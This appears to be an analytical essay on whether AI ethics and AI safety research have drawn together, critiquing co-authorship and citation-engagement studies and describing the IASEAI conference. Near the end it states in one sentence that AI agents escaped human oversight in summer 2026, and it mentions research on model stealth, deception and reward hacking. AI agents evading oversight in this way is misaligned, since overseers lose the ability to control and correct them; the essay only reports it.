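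Even campaigners with roots in the safety field disagree about Anthropic's money. At its New York meeting in March 2026, Humans First promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse donations from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, according to Spitfire News. A candidate who took the pledge would have trouble accepting direct help from Anthropic, but independent committees could still spend money on the candidate's behalf.

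The populist committees may be easier partners for AI ethics because they too object to the power of technology companies. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors give money to Guardrails Alliance. But the alliance had only $742,000 in September, and its largest donor was an OpenAI employee who had given $200,000.

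## Who writes papers with whom, and who cites whom

Co-authorship is a demanding measure of whether AI ethics and AI safety have drawn together, because co-authors have to agree on a question, a method and a conclusion, which takes far more work than signing a letter. Two large studies of the research literature found the fields mostly separate, but their data end in 2025, at about the time the backlash began, so they cannot show how the backlash changed the divide.

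### A map of 6,442 papers

In a study released in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held since 2020. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The others are the two main ethics conferences and a smaller one on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

They searched for papers using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to keep only those whose main topic was AI ethics or AI safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

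Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by its vocabulary. They found 2,874 papers with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

The study defines "safety" broadly enough to include a paper on making a chatbot's answers less harmful, even if its authors have never worried about losing control of AI. It also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much of the safety field publishes. It therefore measures collaboration between two sets of topics, which only partly match the two communities that quarrelled over the pause letter.

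### Collaboration inside each field

In Roytburg and Miller's author network, 83.1% of collaborations linked people of the same group, a measure called homophily. Their percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each.

The figures for the separate fields are lower because a cross-field collaboration counts against both. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. For ethics, the share was 68.2%.

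If these authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, about half of their collaborations would still have been within the same field. The actual share is much higher, so the fields' sizes alone don't explain the separation.

A bigger problem is how Roytburg and Miller treated authors who work on both subjects. They classed 51% of the 4,564 authors as "mixed", but their published percentages for collaborations are consistent only if every author counted was either safety or ethics. They apparently either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to the nearer field. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure omits the people most likely to work across the two fields.

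However, an author could be labeled "mixed" without having read anything by the other community. The safety list contained "AI transparency" and the ethics list contained "transparency", so a single phrase in an abstract could match both.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%. They think this is because a few people write one paper with ethics colleagues and another with safety colleagues. Such a person connects the two literatures even if the colleagues never meet.

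### How many steps apart are the authors?

A shortest path is the smallest number of collaborations that connects two people. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chen, Ana can reach Chen in two steps. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other within three, five and seven steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
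| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To test whether 16.9% is low, they built a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce. They kept every collaboration in place but randomly shuffled the field labels 1,000 times. In these shuffled networks, 21.5% of cross-field pairs were connected within five steps, so the real pairs were about a fifth less likely to be connected this closely than chance would suggest.

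The divide between the fields explains only part of that shortfall. Two ethics authors were less likely to be connected within five steps than an ethics author and a safety author. On average, 19.3% of same-field pairs were connected, also below 21.5%. So roughly half of the shortfall arises because authors who stick to one subject have fewer connections overall.

The gap also narrows with distance. At seven steps, cross-field pairs were only one percentage point behind the average for same-field pairs, which was not a statistically significant difference. A chain of seven co-authors is not collaboration, though, and cross-field pairs did worst at three steps, where people might plausibly introduce each other.

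### Are the links unusually fragile?

Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors from the network, the top 1%'s share fell to zero. They wrote that connectivity dropped far faster than in their null models.

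Their own results do not support the comparison. They used two null models here, one with the shuffled labels and one that randomly rewired the network while keeping each author's number of collaborators the same.

| Share of cross-field paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
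| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, 200 authors removed | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero in all three networks, because the top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, all of whom were removed. The real network was, if anything, slightly more robust than the other two, since its top 5%'s share fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

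When the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled, 52.9% of the paths between the two groups still ran through the same prolific authors, compared with 58.0% under the real labels. Researchers in general seem to be connected through a few people with very many co-authors, and the divide between the fields adds only about five points.

Another result supports the claim more strongly. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the cross-field share of collaborations fell from 16.9% to 9.3%. Well-connected researchers collaborate across fields more often than others, so losing some of them, for example to companies that publish little, would weaken the connection between the fields.

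### How papers treat the other field

Roytburg and Miller left out citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence. A citation can also be hostile, as when an ethics researcher cites a safety paper to attack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to showing how the two fields read each other, because they classified what researchers in each field wrote about the other in 3,555 papers. They released their study in March 2026 and revised it in October.

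A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement meant how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions, and integration meant how far it brought the two fields' concerns into one framework. The model also had to supply quotations and a short explanation.

The engagement and integration scores sort papers into the four modes of engagement. Papers low on both count as disengaged, and papers high on both count as critical bridging. Papers high only on engagement count as radical confrontation, and papers high only on integration count as compartmentalized coexistence.

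By this measure 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. The other 163 divide as follows.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |

Open confrontation was very rare despite the tone of the public quarrel, occurring in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. When ethics researchers did address the other field, though, they confronted it in more than a third of cases, compared with about one in fifteen for safety researchers. One likely reason is that criticism of a research community is a normal subject for an ethics paper, while safety researchers can post their criticism on forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss what people write on social media and on forums such as LessWrong.

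A paper can use the other field's methods, or cite its work in passing, and still count as "disengaged". The model's instructions gave the example of an ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, a safety technique. Such a paper would get the lowest engagement score unless it also discussed the safety field's positions or its relationship with ethics. A paper that cited the other field only briefly got a 2.

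Papers in each field fairly often took up subjects from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted each paper's subjects using separate lists of risks and remedies for the two fields. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the other field's lists. Among confrontational papers, the figures were 30% and 57%, close to those for papers that tried to combine the fields, so these two groups covered much the same subjects.

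### How reliable are the scores?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's work on 272 papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. After the researchers saw the model's reasons, it rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

The higher figures are less independent, because a plausible explanation can lead a reader to accept a doubtful score. The lower figures suggest that people and the model often scored borderline cases differently.

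The model's classification errors hardly affect the conclusion that most papers ignore the other field, but they matter a great deal for the small groups. If the model wrongly moved 1% of the disengaged papers into another mode, that would add 34 papers, more than the entire confrontation group. The 95.4% figure is therefore roughly reliable, but the difference between, say, 59 bridging papers and 72 coexisting ones is much less reliable.

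### Problems that both fields study

The overlap in subjects is uneven. In the ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded bias in automated decisions 843 times, but jailbreaking and cyberattacks only 7 times. Other subjects, such as AI systems that improve themselves and agents that collude, appeared almost entirely in safety papers.

The 163 papers that addressed the other field had more in common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted their arguments into 15 themes, and none was significantly more common in one field than in the other. The most common theme, found in about three-quarters of the papers from each field, was that developers need better evidence before they call a system safe. Ethics researchers complained that benchmarks often lack a clear definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may instead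 detect something simpler, such as the word "not".

Researchers in both fields also wrote that technical protections work only under certain conditions. Sometimes a protection developed in one field causes a harm that the other field studies. For example, methods that make a language model's output less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity would call the change an improvement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study such conflicts systematically and find out whom they harm.

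The two fields had less work in common on public oversight, although campaigners in both were demanding audits. Of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields, 13 dealt with enforceable public oversight, compared with only 1 of the 21 bridging papers from ethics. Ethics papers that confronted the safety field covered it more often, in 7 of 26 cases. Ethics researchers were interested in who should hold companies to account, but they seldom connected the question to the safety literature.

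Papers that addressed the other field were also somewhat more likely than those that did not to mention discrimination as a risk, but less likely to offer a method for reducing unfairness. These differences were not statistically significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed for the number of comparisons they made. If the differences are real, they point to a familiar weakness of joint work, in which a safety paper names discrimination as a concern but leaves the solution to others.

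### Were the fields already converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the language of ethics and safety papers was in each year. They used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and then compared the two fields' lists.

Papers from the two fields became more similar over time. Safety papers moved further towards the average ethics paper than ethics papers did towards the average safety paper. Any later convergence could therefore be part of a trend that began before the backlash.

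The trend may have causes other than growing agreement between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers increasingly write with generative AI, which makes their prose more alike. Both fields also began studying large language models, so an ethics paper on a chatbot's stereotypes and a safety paper on its deceptions would share many words. In their revised study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat the comparison as background and base none of their main conclusions on it.

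### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference that brings the two fields together and has continued since the backlash began. Its steering committee, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, first met in 2024, before the backlash, and the association became a nonprofit that November, according to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. Its founders were responding to the loss of momentum in international AI governance after the 2023 British AI safety summit.

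The first conference took place in Paris in February 2025, the week before Vance's speech there. Participants ended it with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* named Geoffrey Hinton, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Margaret Mitchell among those who conveyed a sense of "existential urgency". Mitchell, one of the four researchers who rejected the pause letter in 2023, might not use Forrester's phrase herself, but she was willing to appear at a conference where Hinton and Russell warned about humanity's future.

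More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. One panel covered human rights and social norms, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. Researchers from DFKI, Germany's national AI research centre, helped organise a workshop on collaboration between disciplines. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since joined the association as an affiliate.

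The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, dated July 2026, contain 58 items. They include a paper on testing frontier models for stealth, another on detecting bias in images and text, a proposal for an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence, and Roytburg and Miller's study. A volume with such different subjects is a good example of compartmentalized coexistence. Roytburg and Miller noted that the association's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks.

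A researcher could go through the conference volume, look up what each paper's authors had published before 2025, and count the teams with members from both fields. If there were hardly any, the two fields would mainly have shared a venue. Many mixed teams would be evidence that meeting in person leads to joint work, although people who attend such a conference are more open to the other field than most.

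The association depends partly on money from AI safety funders. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended $1.85 million for it in February 2025 and $1.95 million in July 2026, according to two grant notices, both titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025, 2026). The first grant, like FLI's grant to Encode, came before Vance's speech.

### A test of the backlash's effect

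Researchers could use the methods of both studies to compare papers from before and after January 2025. They would need each paper's submission date rather than its publication date. They could leave out papers submitted in the first half of 2025 as transitional. They would also need several earlier years, to see how quickly the fields were already converging.

Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by everything they published over the whole period. If an ethics researcher and a safety researcher wrote a paper together in 2026, this method would probably label both as "mixed" authors, and their paper might then not be counted as a cross-field collaboration. Labelling people only by what they had written before 2025 would solve this, but newcomers would need a separate count.

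Attributing a rise in joint papers to the backlash would still require a comparison group. Suppose the cross-field share of collaborations rose from 17% to 22% among researchers in the United States and from 17% to 21% among those elsewhere. Most of the rise would then have a cause common to both groups, such as better models, leaving only one percentage point to attribute to American politics. Since the backlash also reached Britain, a better comparison might be between American researchers who lost federal grants because of it and similar researchers who kept theirs.

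Anthropic's Mythos model arrived in April 2026, and AI agents escaped human oversight that summer. These events gave ethics researchers a new reason to take the safety field seriously, regardless of what officials thought of either field. Papers submitted between mid-2025 and April 2026 would therefore give the clearest evidence of the backlash's effect. Many have already appeared in conference proceedings, so someone could begin studying them now.

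Co-authorship may change too slowly to reflect a shift in attitudes, so the test should include citations. Researchers could calculate the share of each paper's references that are to the other field, then read a sample of the citing passages and classify each citation as friendly, hostile or routine. The people classifying them should not know the paper's year, because anyone who expects a reconciliation after 2025 will be tempted to see one in the passages.

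The main difficulty would be small numbers. About 1.7% of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied were critical bridging, or 17 in a year with 1,000 papers. A rise to 25 the next year could easily be chance. The researchers would have to combine several years or collect many more papers. They could also ask the new co-authors why they chose to work together.
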